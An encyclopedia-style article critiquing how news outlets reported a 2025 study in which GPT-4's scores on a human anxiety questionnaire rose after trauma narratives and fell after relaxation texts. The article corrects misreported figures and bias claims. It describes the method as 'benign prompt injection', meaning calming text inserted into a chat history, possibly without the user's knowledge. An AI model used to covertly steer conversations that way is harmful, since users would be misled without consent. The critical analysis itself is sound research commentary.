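# Media coverage and criticism of Ziv Ben-Zion's "anxious chatbot" study

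## What the 2025 study measured

On 3 March 2025, *npj Digital Medicine* published *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, a short paper by Ziv Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues. They tested GPT-4, a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue or answer text) that ran in the chatbot ChatGPT. They reported that GPT-4 gave more anxious answers to a human anxiety questionnaire when an account of a traumatic event came before the questions, and less anxious answers when a relaxation exercise followed the account. Fortune, The New York Times, public radio and many other outlets covered the result, often in language that suggested the chatbot had feelings. Critics objected to the word "anxiety". Ben-Zion, the lead author, says that the model feels nothing but that its behavior measurably shifts.

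Ben-Zion is a clinical neuroscientist who studies post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). According to the University of Haifa's *Ben-Zion Ziv, Dr*, he completed a doctorate at Tel Aviv University on what predicts the course of PTSD symptoms, then did postdoctoral research at Yale. The Transmitter's *Ziv Ben-Zion* lists his current posts as assistant professor of public health at Haifa and adjunct assistant professor of psychiatry at Yale.

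The team started from the fact that people already talk to chatbots about their mental health. Products such as Woebot and Wysa deliver exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, and their users may type in very distressing things. An earlier experiment, on which three of the co-authors had also worked, had found that anxiety-inducing prompts made a model's answers more biased. Retraining a model to resist this takes data, computing power and human supervision, so the team looked for a method that needed fewer resources. The least demanding option was to add more text, since a calming passage might reverse the effect of an upsetting one. In an interview for Marketplace's public radio report *AI chatbots mimic human anxiety, study finds* (2025), Ben-Zion said the team tried meditation and mindfulness on GPT-4 because they are "first-line treatments for anxiety or stress" in people.

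### The questionnaire

The psychologist Charles Spielberger's State-Trait Anxiety Inventory has two halves of twenty items each. One measures trait anxiety, how anxious a person generally is, and the other measures state anxiety, how anxious the person is at this moment. Spielberger compared trait and state anxiety to potential and kinetic energy in a passage of the manual that its publisher, Mind Garden, reprints in *State-Trait Anxiety Inventory for Adults*. Ben-Zion and colleagues used only the state half, the STAI-s.

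Two of its items are "I am tense" and "I am worried". The respondent picks one of four answers: "Not at all" (1 point), "A little" (2), "Somewhat" (3) or "Very much so" (4). Some items describe calm rather than anxiety, such as "I feel calm", an example in *Is the mental health of couples with twins more at risk?*. The standard scoring reverses the points for these items, so a higher total always means more anxiety. The total for the 20 items ranges from 20 to 80.

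Ben-Zion and colleagues interpreted the totals with bands that researchers use for people, in which 20 to 37 means no or low anxiety, 38 to 44 moderate, and 45 to 80 high. Their reference for these bands is a paper on patients receiving eye injections. The cutoffs are conventions that vary between researchers. *Comparison of the effect of self-selected and prescribed moderate-intensity aerobic exercise*, a trial in young women, classes scores of 31 to 49 as intermediate and 50 or above as high.

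Mind Garden says the test is for people aged 16 and over who read at sixth-grade level or better. Their state scores rise with danger or stress and fall with relaxation training. The team looked for the same pattern in GPT-4. Whether a test built for people suits a language model at all is a separate dispute.

### Twenty separate questions

Between November 2023 and March 2024, the researchers sent automated requests to one version of GPT-4, gpt-4-1106-preview, through OpenAI's programming interface rather than chatting with it in ChatGPT. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to 0, so the same input should produce the same answer, or nearly the same.

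The researchers sent GPT-4 one questionnaire item per request and asked it to answer for its "current state". Each request began with a system instruction, which is text placed before the user's message that tells a model how to behave. This instruction asked GPT-4, among other things, to imagine being human. The text for the condition, if there was one, came next, followed by the questionnaire item. A completed questionnaire took twenty requests, with the same texts before each item.

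What changed between the three conditions was the middle part:

- At baseline there was no added text.
- In the trauma condition, a first-person trauma narrative of about 300 words stood before the item.
- In the relaxation condition, the same kind of narrative came first, then a relaxation text of about 300 words, then the item.

Each of the twenty questionnaire items went to GPT-4 in a fresh request, so nothing carried over from one item to the next. No patient was involved, and GPT-4 had no chance to reply to the story before the item arrived. The experiment did not change the model's weights, the numbers fixed by its training. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, call a state of this kind "in-context", meaning that it lasts only while the text that induces it is present and that a fresh conversation removes it. Ben-Zion and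 colleagues leave multi-turn exchanges, which they describe as closer to real-world use, to future research.

GPT-4, the model being tested, wrote the first drafts of four of the study's five trauma narratives, though The Jewish Press (2025) described them as "real-life traumatic stories". These four describe a car accident, an ambush, a natural disaster and an attack by a stranger, and two senior authors edited them to match in style and length. The fifth, a military narrative, is a text used to train psychologists and psychiatrists. The researchers produced the relaxation texts in a similar way, starting from a mindfulness program for veterans with PTSD. The variations focused on bodily sensations, a sunset or a winter landscape, and for a fifth version the researchers asked GPT to write an exercise suitable for chatbots.

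Prompt injection means inserting text into a model's input to change what the model does, usually with bad intent. The paper proposes a benevolent use of this technique, which Tobias Spiller, the Zurich psychiatrist who led the study with Ben-Zion, called "benign prompt injection" in the university's press release, UZH News' *ChatGPT on the Couch?*. He described putting calming text "into the chat history". In the experiment, that history was one block of text, with the trauma first and the exercise after it. In a real therapy app, the operator would add passages to a user's conversation, perhaps without the user's knowledge. The paper flags transparency and consent as open problems.

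### The scores

| Condition | Completed questionnaires | Average total | Band for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 30.8 | no or low anxiety |
| After a trauma narrative | 25 | 67.8 | high anxiety |
| After a trauma narrative and a relaxation text | 25 | 44.4 | border of moderate and high |

GPT-4's total of 67.8 averages about 3.4 points on each of the 20 items, so its typical answer to "I am tense" lay between "Somewhat" and "Very much so". Its baseline of 30.8 averages about 1.5 points per item, between "Not at all" and "A little". That would be rather calm for a person. *Cannabis containing equivalent concentrations of delta-9-tetrahydrocannabinol (THC) and cannabidiol (CBD)*, a study that used the same scale, puts the norm for healthy adults at 36 to 38.

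The average score rose to 61.6 after the accident story, 63.6 after the attack by a stranger, 65.0 after the ambush, 71.4 after the natural disaster and 77.2 after the military narrative. Two of the five runs with the military narrative scored 79, one point below the scale's maximum, so a more harrowing text could hardly have raised the score further.

Five runs of the accident story produced totals from 58 to 65, although a temperature of 0 might be expected to give identical results. The totals probably varied because the researchers shuffled the order of the four answers and the numbers attached to them, which they did because language models are sensitive to both. The spread between runs therefore mostly reflects layout and is not comparable to the spread between people in a clinical study. The researchers also reworded the items, in case GPT-4 was repeating answers from its training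 text. They write that the scores rose "significantly", though the methods section describes averages and standard deviations and no significance test. The lack of a test hardly matters for a rise of 37 points on a 60-point range.

The team ran each of the 25 pairings of story and relaxation exercise only once. On average, the exercises lowered the anxiety score by about a third, though it stayed well above baseline. The exercise that GPT had written for chatbots did best, returning the average score to the lowest band at 35.6. The winter scene did worst, with an average of 54. Ben-Zion and colleagues don't explain the difference, and one run per pairing is weak evidence for a ranking. Scores after the military story stayed high with all five exercises, averaging 61.6, the same score the accident story had produced without relaxation.

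### The two neutral texts

Any 300 words placed before a question might change how a language model answers it, so the team ran a control for each of the experiment's two steps. For the trauma condition, they replaced the story with a text GPT-4 had written about two-chamber legislatures. For the relaxation condition, they kept the trauma story and replaced the exercise with an extract from a vacuum cleaner manual. The UZH News press release blurs this distinction by presenting the manual as the text that the researchers compared with the traumatic stories.

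The legislature text produced lower scores than any of the trauma narratives, and the manual reduced scores less than any of the relaxation exercises. The paper describes these results only in words, and the control scores are in an online repository. The content of the texts made the difference, since length alone does not explain the rise in scores or most of the fall.

A later re-run supports that reading. Schulz and Scheuber used the original materials to repeat the experiment on four newer models from four developers: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. In all four, the score rose after the trauma narratives and fell after the relaxation texts. The vacuum cleaner manual had also lowered the score somewhat in the 2025 data, but it did not in the new runs, which if anything makes the contrast between the relaxation texts and the manual clearer than in the original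 study. An exact repetition is no longer possible because OpenAI has retired gpt-4-1106-preview. *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the company's developer forum, gives a shutdown date of 23 October 2026, though one user there complains that the model had already gone in March.

### "Anxiety", with and without quotation marks

The paper includes two disclaimers that make clear it does not claim GPT-4 suffers. In the main text, Ben-Zion and colleagues explain that they use "state anxiety" metaphorically, for GPT-4's answers on scales designed for humans, and do not intend "to anthropomorphize the model", that is, to attribute human traits to it. In the methods section, they add that language models are "not able to experience emotions in a human way".

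A quick reader could think the paper claims that GPT-4 feels anxiety. The paper twice describes its aim as "taking Chat-GPT to therapy", and its abstract recommends managing the "emotional states" of language models. Those phrases are in quotation marks in the original, but others are not. The title uses the term state anxiety without them, and the discussion says that exercises "effectively reduced GPT-4's anxiety" and, a few lines later, that "GPT-4 is negatively affected by emotional text". The abstract, which is as far as many readers get, puts "anxiety" in quotation marks once and then uses the more careful "reported anxiety", but it includes neither of the paper's disclaimers. "Reported anxiety" is the accurate term because the study measured a STAI-s total computed from a model's answers and did not claim that the model feels anything.

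### What the team did not measure

The study's largest gap is that it did not test for bias, either after the trauma narratives or after the relaxation exercises, although its stated hypothesis was that relaxation prompts could reduce biases that depend on a model's state. Ben-Zion told Marketplace that the evidence on that point came from "a previous study".

The study did not measure the quality of advice either. GPT-4 only chose repeatedly among four answers. It gave no advice, so the scores cannot show whether a chatbot scoring 68 gives worse help than one scoring 31. Ben-Zion and colleagues say others should now examine, among other things, performance on practical tasks such as medical decisions. They also concede that they tested a single model, that their questionnaire is "inherently human-centric", and that the length or phrasing of the texts might have influenced the results.

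No human users took part in the study. Ben-Zion and his coauthors suggest in the abstract that managing a model's "emotional states" can make conversations between people and AI safer, but the study has no data on such conversations. In the Marketplace interview, Ben-Zion said the real worry was that a vulnerable person in distress would tell a chatbot about a trauma and get harmful advice.

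## Press releases, Fortune and the claim about bias

Many news reports said that an "anxious" ChatGPT gives more racist and sexist answers, and that calming it makes the answers fairer. The 2025 study tested neither claim. The first comes from an earlier experiment, mostly on older models. The second began as a hypothesis in the 2025 paper, but Fortune presented it as a result.

### The experiment behind the claim

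In *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, the generation before GPT-4. They had it write texts of about 100 words on something that made it feel sad and anxious, something that made it feel happy and relaxed, or a fact it knew, such as the history of the chocolate chip cookie. They then gave it a 21-item anxiety questionnaire (not the STAI-s) with one of these texts placed before it, and averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 4. GPT-3.5 scored 2.53 after the anxious texts, 2.03 after the factual ones and 1.77 after the happy ones. The 300 people who filled in the same questionnaire averaged 1.98.

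The team then placed the texts before questions from an existing test of social bias. Each question describes a short scene and offers three answers. In one scene, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the grandson is struggling with the app. The model has to say who was not comfortable using the phone. Choosing the grandfather follows the stereotype about old people and contradicts the text. GPT-3.5 gave more biased answers after the anxious texts than after the happy ones. It also earned the most in a simple slot-machine game after the happy texts. Later statements that "anxiety" harms a model's performance are based on this game result.

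In 2024 the team revised the paper and gave it a more careful title, *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*. Of the 12 models in the revision, six answered the questionnaire consistently, meaning that their answers changed little when the researchers shuffled the options or reworded the items. These were GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude-1, Google's text-bison-1 and the open-source Falcon-40b-instruct. The researchers gave these six the bias test after anxious texts of varying strength, after neutral texts, and with no added text.

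In four of the six models, a higher anxiety score went along with a higher chance of a biased answer. The exceptions were Claude-1 and GPT-4. One of the four, Falcon, already gave biased answers to 95% of the questions with no added text, so it had little room to get worse.

The 2025 study used GPT-4, so this exception matters a great deal for the news stories. It does not prove that GPT-4 is immune. Coda-Forno and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had been trained on the test questions, because OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical report on the model. They also separately examined the answers that changed after a model read an anxious text. With three options, random changes would produce a biased answer 66.7% of the time. In every model except Claude-1, at least 80% of the changed answers were biased. GPT-4's changed answers therefore leaned towards bias, even though its bias did not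 rise with its anxiety score.

Even neutral passages seem to have made answers more biased, since the models were generally least biased with no added text, although the link between anxiety score and bias also held within the neutral texts. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggested avoiding lengthy passages before a question. That advice is in tension with the remedy in the 2025 paper, which adds more text. A relaxation text might reduce bias by offsetting the trauma story, or increase it by making the input longer. Finding out would require giving a model an upsetting text, then a relaxing one, and then the bias questions, which neither team did.

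Ben-Zion and colleagues cite the 2023 version of the earlier paper, which tested only GPT-3.5, for the statement that anxiety-inducing prompts worsen bias in "Chat-GPT". They cite the 2024 revision to show that GPT-4 answers anxiety questionnaires consistently, but they do not mention that GPT-4's bias did not follow its anxiety score. A press officer or reporter working from the 2025 paper would have had no reason to suspect this.

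More recent work points to weaker effects, at least outside social bias. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked small, newer models to imagine an emotional scene and then play a card-gambling game. On average, the emotion did not significantly change the models' choices, though anger made some models less sensitive to losses.

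### The two universities' texts

The University of Zurich issued its press release on 3 March 2025, the day the paper appeared. The university wrote in the opening paragraph that language models, "like humans, respond to therapy". The picture caption makes a stronger claim, that if ChatGPT takes in negative content, for example in psychotherapy, "the chatbot itself must be treated over time".

The university then wrote in UZH News that frightened people feel more resentment, which reinforces stereotypes, and that ChatGPT "reacts similarly", so that negative content causes it "to behave in a more racist or sexist manner". This claim is background, since its paragraph in the release begins "Research shows" and the account of the new experiment starts two paragraphs later. But the university named no source for it and listed only the 2025 paper under "Literature", so a reporter in a hurry could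 easily mistake it for a finding of the new study. Near the end of the release, the university did list the effect of "emotional stability" on performance among the open questions.

The Star's *How artificial intelligence can mimic our emotions, increasing the risk of bias* (2025), an AFP Relaxnews story, shows how quickly the distinction disappeared. It credits the Zurich researchers with uncovering the "surprising phenomenon" that models become more biased after accounts of accidents or natural disasters, but the passage it then quotes from the paper concerns only reported anxiety.

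The Jewish Press ran what appears to be the University of Haifa's release, which presents background to the study as a result. It lists among the findings that traumatic stories "influenced its performance, and intensified existing biases (e.g., racism and sexism)", but the study measured neither performance nor bias. It also quotes Ben-Zion as saying that anxiety can worsen people's biases "and we observed a similar effect in AI models".

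Three of Ben-Zion's co-authors had observed something like the claimed bias in the earlier experiment, but he was not part of that team. Almost any reader would take "we" in a release about a new study to refer to that study, so reporters who presented the claim as a finding of the 2025 study were repeating what he appeared to have told them.

### Fortune, March 2025

The best-known version is *ChatGPT gets ‘anxiety’ from violent user inputs* by Sasha Rogelberg (2025), which Fortune published on 9 March. In the rest of the headline, researchers are "teaching the chatbot mindfulness techniques to ‘soothe’ it". The inverted commas around "anxiety" and "soothe" signal some distance, but the other words are less careful. "Violent user inputs" is inaccurate because no user typed anything in the experiment, and two of the five stories were about a car accident and a natural disaster. "Teaching"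 suggests that the model retained something, which it did not. In the article's first sentence, Rogelberg drops the inverted commas and writes that chatbots "can have trouble coping with anxieties from the outside world".

Two paragraphs later, Rogelberg wrote that ChatGPT's "anxiety" "manifests as moodiness toward users" and as a greater likelihood of racist or sexist answers, "according to researchers". The claim about racism and sexism was already in both universities' texts, but the word "moodiness" was in neither of them, nor in the paper. Ben-Zion may have used the word when Fortune interviewed him, but the study contains no evidence of moodiness. Rogelberg also called the biased answers a form of hallucination, a term that normally refers to a model stating something false as fact, not to prejudice.

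The article's most serious error is in the next paragraph, where Rogelberg wrote that after breathing techniques and guided meditations, ChatGPT "calmed down and responded more objectively to users" than it did without them. This second half of the claim about bias went beyond the releases, neither of which reported that relaxation had made the answers more objective. The Zurich release said only that the method "could improve the stability and reliability" of AI in sensitive settings. In the Haifa release, Ben-Zion said the results challenged the idea that language models are "objective and neutral", which may be where the word "objectively" came from.

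NDTV reworded the sentence in *ChatGPT's Anxiety Increases With Trauma Prompts And Decreases With Mindfulness, Study Shows*, which quotes Ben-Zion's interview with Fortune. It wrote that "only after" the prompt injection had the chatbot "replied objectively". Fortune had reported a difference of degree, but NDTV's wording implies that GPT-4 had not been objective at all until the researchers calmed it.

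In its fifth paragraph, Fortune reported Ben-Zion's view that AI models do not experience human emotions, introduced by "To be sure", along with the explanation that chatbots have learned from internet text to mimic human responses. This is accurate and matches the disclaimers in the paper. But the article had already described a chatbot that struggles to cope, turns moody and calms down, and the correction applies to all of that without making clear which parts to discard.

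Ben-Zion's own quotations in the article are mostly about other topics, including his enthusiasm for using language models in research on people. Experiments take a lot of time and money, he said, whereas "we can use ChatGPT to understand better human behavior and psychology", and he called it a "quick and cheap and easy-to-use tool". Rogelberg added that this would not replace more complicated research designs. The study does not provide enough support for the proposal. GPT-4's scores moved in the direction one would expect of a person's, but the team did not give the same stories to human volunteers, so it could not compare the size or pattern of the shift with a human one. The fall in scores after a relaxation exercise could also simply reflect what people have written about such exercises.

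He was more cautious about therapy, though the headline barely reflected this. He suggested that ChatGPT might one day receive calming text automatically before it answers a user in distress, but said "we're not there yet" about relying on AI in place of psychologists and psychiatrists. He did not aim to replace therapists, and was "not sure" that AI could do so even in the future. He thought a properly trained model could instead be a "third person in the room", taking over administrative tasks or helping a patient think through information and options from a professional.

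Rogelberg illustrated the dangers with a lawsuit against Character.AI, an app for talking to AI-generated characters. A mother in Florida had sued the company in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, alleging that the app was addictive and had engaged him in abusive and sexual interactions. The case has no evident connection with a model's answers to an anxiety questionnaire, though it is a reason to worry about chatbots and vulnerable users.

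### Fortune, December 2025

On 30 December 2025 Fortune republished Rogelberg's article under the same headline and noted at the end that a version of it first appeared in March. The section on mental health is largely different, and a survey by Sentio University replaces a Washington Post report on people who turn to chatbots for help. In the survey, nearly half of the language model users who reported mental health challenges said they had used the models for support.

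The new text replaces the Character.AI case with material on OpenAI. It mentions several wrongful-death lawsuits against the company, including one alleging that ChatGPT intensified "paranoid delusions" that led to a murder-suicide. It also cites a New York Times investigation that found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while using ChatGPT; nine of them went to hospital and three died. Rogelberg also reported that OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations, had made crisis hotlines easier to reach and had added reminders to take breaks. In October the company said the rate of answers that fell short of its standards for such conversations had dropped by 65%. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

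These additions made the article more useful on the risks of chatbots, but they also changed what the study seemed to be about. The claim that ChatGPT becomes "anxious" and moody appeared alongside a lawsuit over another company's product in March, and alongside deaths that plaintiffs blamed on ChatGPT itself in December. A reader could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the study helped to explain those deaths.

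Fortune kept the sentences about bias, moodiness and more objective answers. It changed "hallucinations" to "hallucination" and "compared to" to "compared with", but left the claims unchanged. Nine months earlier, Ben-Zion had told Marketplace that the bias result came from a previous study.

### The National and Euronews

Other outlets relied on the Zurich release to different degrees. Combs quoted the university's passage on racism and sexism word for word, and attributed it correctly, in *'Anxious' AI responds well to therapy, study finds*, an article for The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates. The newspaper added a photo caption that read "Researchers say AI models can feel stressed." The university's own wording was already loose, but it said only that distressing news can "cause stress and anxiety" in language models, not that the models feel stress.

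Desmarais's Euronews article, *Taking ChatGPT to 'therapy' for anxiety helps with bias, researchers say*, clearly drew on the paper itself, because it includes the researchers' warning that the questionnaire is "inherently human-centric", which neither university's text nor Fortune mentioned. But its headline presents lower bias as an established benefit, while the paper describes only a "potential strategy". Euronews also wrongly named the journal as Nature. The study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*, a separate journal that the same publisher hosts on Nature's website, and the mistake gave a short paper on one model the prestige of a much more selective journal.

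In another error, Euronews described the relaxation method as a kind of fine-tuning, or further training, that needs "substantial" data and human oversight. Ben-Zion and colleagues had cited fine-tuning's need for these as a reason to use relaxation texts, which they presented as a cheaper alternative.

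## The New York Times report and its critics

The New York Times left out the claim that an "anxious" ChatGPT gives more racist and sexist answers. Alexander Nazaryan's article of 17 March 2025, which The Star republished as *Digital therapists get stressed too, study finds*, is mainly about people who use chatbots for therapy. Nazaryan quoted three people outside the study, one of whom, Jesse Anderson, spotted a weakness in the experiment.

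### GPT-4 as therapist

The article begins "Even chatbots get the blues" and reports that ChatGPT shows signs of anxiety when "its users share" stories of crime, war or car accidents. Nazaryan then writes that stressed chatbots are less likely to be useful in therapy. But the researchers supplied all the stories and did not test whether GPT-4 was useful to anyone.

The article gives better reasons for concern elsewhere. Human therapists are in short supply, and people are turning to chatbots instead. Spiller, a practising psychiatrist, said "I have patients who use these tools" and wanted a conversation about their use with vulnerable people. That conversation would be sensible even if the questionnaire scores had not changed. Nazaryan's two examples are a 28-year-old woman who fell in love with ChatGPT and a 14-year-old boy who took his own life after becoming attached to a chatbot. Both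 concern what happens to users and have no evident link to a chatbot's "stress".

GPT-4's role in the experiment was closer to a patient's than a therapist's, though Nazaryan calls it "the AI therapist" and "the therapy chatbot". The researchers asked about its current state and gave it exercises with lines such as "Picture yourself on a tropical beach". A test of a digital therapist would present the trauma as a client's message and examine the reply.

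Ben-Zion told Nazaryan that he wanted to know whether a chatbot without consciousness could still respond to complex emotional situations as a person might. If it behaves somewhat like a human, he said, "maybe we can treat it like a human". This passing reference to consciousness is the closest the article comes to the paper's disclaimers.

### The instruction to imagine being human

According to Nazaryan, Ben-Zion inserted the words "Imagine yourself being a human being with emotions" into the chatbot's "source code". The words were part of the system instruction that opened each request. Anyone who uses OpenAI's programming interface can write such an instruction without changing the company's software. The term "source code" wrongly suggests that the researchers had rebuilt ChatGPT.

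Anderson, whom the article describes as an AI expert, suspected that this wording might be producing "more emotion than normal". Ben-Zion replied that a digital therapist, like a human one, needs access to the full range of emotional experience. "For mental health support," he said, "you need some degree of sensitivity, right?"

The reply is about what a good digital therapist should be like, but Anderson had asked what produced the scores. It also confuses noticing a client's distress, which a therapist has to do, with reporting one's own tension or worry, which the STAI-s measures. Ben-Zion and colleagues make a similar distinction in the paper, writing that human therapists stay composed during exposure-based therapy while still empathizing with the patient.

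Anderson's objection does not overturn the main result. All three conditions included a system instruction, and GPT-4 scored only 30.8 at baseline, so the instruction alone did not produce high scores. If the conditions shared the same instruction, the 37-point rise after the trauma narratives must have come from the narratives.

The instruction to imagine being a human with emotions may, however, have affected the size of the rise by making GPT-4's answers more responsive to the stories. After that instruction and a first-person account of an ambush, the most likely answers are those of someone who has just survived an ambush. Without the instruction, GPT-4 might have answered as a program that has no feelings, and scored near the minimum of 20 with or without a story. The paper gives no scores for that case. Testing this would require giving the questionnaire under four conditions, with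 and without the instruction and with and without a trauma narrative, then comparing the rise with the instruction to the rise without it.

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) includes instructions that could be used for such a test. One tells a model to answer questionnaires, including the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, as "a typical human" would. Another tells it to answer from its "experience as a Large Language Model". Adding the trauma narratives after each instruction would show how much of the rise in anxiety scores depends on the human role.

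As a related check, Schulz and Scheuber propose telling a copy of the model to play a character without giving it the upsetting text. If the copy's scores stay low, the character alone does not explain the rise. The 2025 baseline roughly does this for the character "a human being with emotions", but not for a more specific one, such as a soldier after a firefight, and the story may well have supplied such a character.

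Anderson's point matters for ordinary use of ChatGPT, because someone who tells it about a car crash does not normally ask it to imagine being human first. The study therefore can't support the article's opening claim about what happens when "users" share such stories.

### Carr's objection to the metaphor

Nicholas Carr, whose books *The Shallows* and *Superbloom* criticize modern technology, told Nazaryan by email that the study "testifies to the perversity of our time". He complained that lonely Americans now tell themselves that talking with computers can relieve their malaise, an objection that applies to any work on therapy chatbots. More specifically, he thought it was ethically wrong to blur human feelings with what a computer produces, even as a metaphor.

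Ben-Zion and colleagues say in the paper that they use "state anxiety" metaphorically, but this does not answer Carr, who objects to the metaphor itself. The two sides agree on the facts, as Ben-Zion told Marketplace a week later that chatbots don't have emotions. The disclaimer corrects readers who think the paper attributes feelings to GPT-4, but it doesn't address how the word "anxiety" may influence people who know it is a metaphor.

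There is some evidence of such steering. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a trial that compared an AI therapy program with ChatGPT, cites the finding as metaphorical "state anxiety" but then takes it as a sign that chatbots may need special prompting to respond well to anxious input. The 2025 study did not examine how GPT-4 responds to anxious people, so the metaphor led to a practical conclusion that the data do not support, even though the paper labeled it as a metaphor.

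Popular coverage was sometimes even less precise. Laptop Mag's *ChatGPT needs therapy. Humans are hard to process* tells readers that language models "don't feel" and "don't suffer", then adds "(At least, we hope.)". Earlier, the article says that anxiety caused the chatbot "to act out in bizarre ways".

Carr did not say whom the metaphor harms or how. Some shorthand is hard to avoid when the exact description is "the STAI-s total computed from GPT-4's answers", but Ben-Zion and his colleagues already had a better one in "reported anxiety". Using it throughout, including in the title, would have answered much of the objection without weakening the science. Nazaryan prints no reply to Carr, though Ben-Zion later said that the terminology was controversial.

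### Dobson on training

James E. Dobson, a cultural scholar who advises Dartmouth College on AI, said that users should know exactly how developers trained the chatbots, because trust in language models "depends upon knowing something about their origins". His point concerns companies such as OpenAI more than the experiment.

However, disclosing a chatbot's training would not cover the remedy that Ben-Zion and colleagues propose, because an operator would add the calming text after training.

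### The scores in the Times

Nazaryan writes that ChatGPT scored 30.8 "after reading the vacuum cleaner manual". The 30.8 was the baseline score, with no added text, and the manual was the control for the relaxation exercises. The mistake probably began with the University of Zurich's press release, which had already confused the two controls. It makes the experiment look better controlled than it was, because readers will assume that both the low and high scores followed a long text. The researchers did run such a comparison, but with the passage on legislatures.

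The article also puts "severe anxiety" at 60 or above, whereas the paper's "high" band starts at 45. Such cutoffs vary, and GPT-4 averaged more than 60 after every trauma narrative, so the choice hardly affects the rise in its scores. But it makes the exercises look more successful in the Times than in the paper, because the final average of 44.4 is far below 60 but only just below 45. Even 44.4 may be slightly too low, since the 25 individual scores in the paper's table average 45.3, just inside the high band.

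The article's most misleading error is that it compares averages from different sets of narratives. Nazaryan gives 77.2, the average after the military narrative alone, and then says the score fell to 44.4, the average after relaxation for all five narratives.

| Scores compared | After trauma | After relaxation | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military narrative only | 77.2 | 61.6 | 15.6 |
| All five narratives | 67.8 | 44.4 | 23.4 |
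| As given in the Times | 77.2 | 44.4 | 32.8 |

For the military narrative, the score fell by less than half as much as the article implies. The score after the exercises, 61.6, still counts as severe by the article's threshold. The exercises reduced the score least for this story, which Nazaryan chose as the example.

Nazaryan then presents the exercise written by ChatGPT as a further step, though the 44.4 score already includes it as one of the five exercises. Ben-Zion said it reduced the anxiety "almost to baseline". That is fair on average, since the score after this exercise was 35.6 and the baseline was 30.8, but when the exercise followed the military narrative, the score was still 45.

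### HealthDay's version

The health news service HealthDay published its own version the next day and named the Times as its source. HealthDay's *Chatbots Show Signs of Anxiety, Study Finds* (2025) repeats that ChatGPT scored 30.8 after the vacuum cleaner manual, and that its score later fell from 77.2 to 44.4. It also makes the second error worse by giving 77.2 as the score after "distressing stories" in general, for which the average was 67.8. Nazaryan had tied the 77.2 to the military scenario.

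HealthDay kept the quotations from Carr and Dobson but left out Anderson, so its story no longer mentioned that the researchers had told the chatbot to imagine being human. It still told readers that chatbots may get "stressed" by upsetting stories "just like humans". Powers Health, a hospital system, republished the HealthDay story on its website.

The correct figures were easy to find in the paper. Despite its jokes, Laptop Mag correctly reported that the average score rose from 30.8 to 67.8. Klement, who writes an investing newsletter, reported the fall in the average from 67.8 to 44.4 and included the paper's own score bands.

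### Other criticism of the study

Little other published criticism seems to address this study specifically. Klement thought the study was "going too far", because ChatGPT's answers simply depend on what people have asked it before, and concluded that language models will always be unreliable. The explanation is sound, but the conclusion does not follow from it, because a chatbot has to use earlier messages to hold a conversation.

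Schulz and Scheuber tested a similar suspicion. Language models learn from text that includes descriptions of how people react to trauma and how they answer questionnaires. GPT-4 could therefore have produced the rise and fall in its scores by continuing the text in the most likely way. If so, other models trained on similar text should be able to predict the scores.

For this they used Claude, Gemini and Llama, the three non-OpenAI models from their re-run. All three generated replies denying knowledge of the 2025 study. Schulz and Scheuber then asked them what a person would score after reading the study's texts. The models correctly predicted the direction and size of both the rise and the fall, but not the scores for each condition.

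Schulz and Scheuber conclude that the experiment cannot distinguish an anxiety-like state from a continuation of the text. They do not claim to have shown that GPT-4 has no such state, since a model with one would give the same answers. Their check on whether the study was in the models' training data is also limited, because a model may have been trained on a paper without being able to describe it.

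Lin (2025) calls this problem "mechanistic substitution" in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a general review of psychological tests on language models. Next-word prediction generates an answer that, in a person, would come from a psychological process. Lin argues that a questionnaire that is valid for people does not stay valid just because a language model can give plausible answers to it.

The same doubt applies to the claim that the exercises worked as therapy. Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 relaxation texts only after a trauma narrative, so they could not tell whether the exercises relieved the narrative's effect or would have lowered the score anyway. Schulz and Scheuber point to a 2026 experiment in which Wekenborg and colleagues gave a mindfulness text to models they had not first made "sad" or "anxious". The models' ratings of those emotions still fell by more than half.

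## Ben-Zion's position: no feelings, but a measurable shift

Ben-Zion gave the fullest account of his view in an interview with Marketplace on 25 March 2025. He said that language models have no feelings and only mirror the human text they learned from. He also said that upsetting text shifts both their answers to an anxiety questionnaire and their later behavior. Hardly anyone disputes that GPT-4's answers changed, but it is much less clear that the score measures anything like anxiety, or that a higher score goes with different behavior.

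### What he told interviewers

Marketplace's host, Meghan McCarty Carino, asked why breathing exercises should work on a program without a body. Ben-Zion said that many texts on the internet describe mindfulness exercises and report that they reduce anxiety, so he guessed that the model may recognize such an exercise and then give less anxious answers. He added that this was not a real reduction in anxiety, since the models "didn't really have anxiety."

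His critics give almost the same explanation. Schulz and Scheuber suspected that GPT-4 was continuing the text in the most likely way, and Klement had a similar view. They disagree with Ben-Zion more about what to call the result than about the mechanism.

Ben-Zion's own wording wavered. He spoke three times of "so-called anxiety", but he also said that the traumatic stories had all more than doubled "the level of anxiety of the model" and brought it close to the human maximum. (The accident story exactly doubled the baseline score, from 30.8 to 61.6.)

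Ben-Zion's claims about behavior went beyond his own data. He said that anxiety scores rise and that "because of that, or in consequence of that", models give more prejudiced answers. He credited this to an earlier study by Coda-Forno and colleagues. But that team gave the questionnaire and the bias test separately, each after the same kinds of text, so the text could have changed both results without one causing the other. GPT-4 was also one of the two models in that study whose bias did not rise with its anxiety score.

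The claim appeared again in Science Friday's *‘Tron: Ares’ And What Happens When AI Gets The Feels* (2025), a film newsletter by Emma Lee Gometz. Gometz handled it better than most reporters by crediting the bias result to separate research and calling it a correlation. Ben-Zion was less careful. Although neither experiment included any users, he said that people who use ChatGPT for emotional support don't know "that something happened in the background", and that they then get more biased responses.

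### From the chatbot's state to the user's

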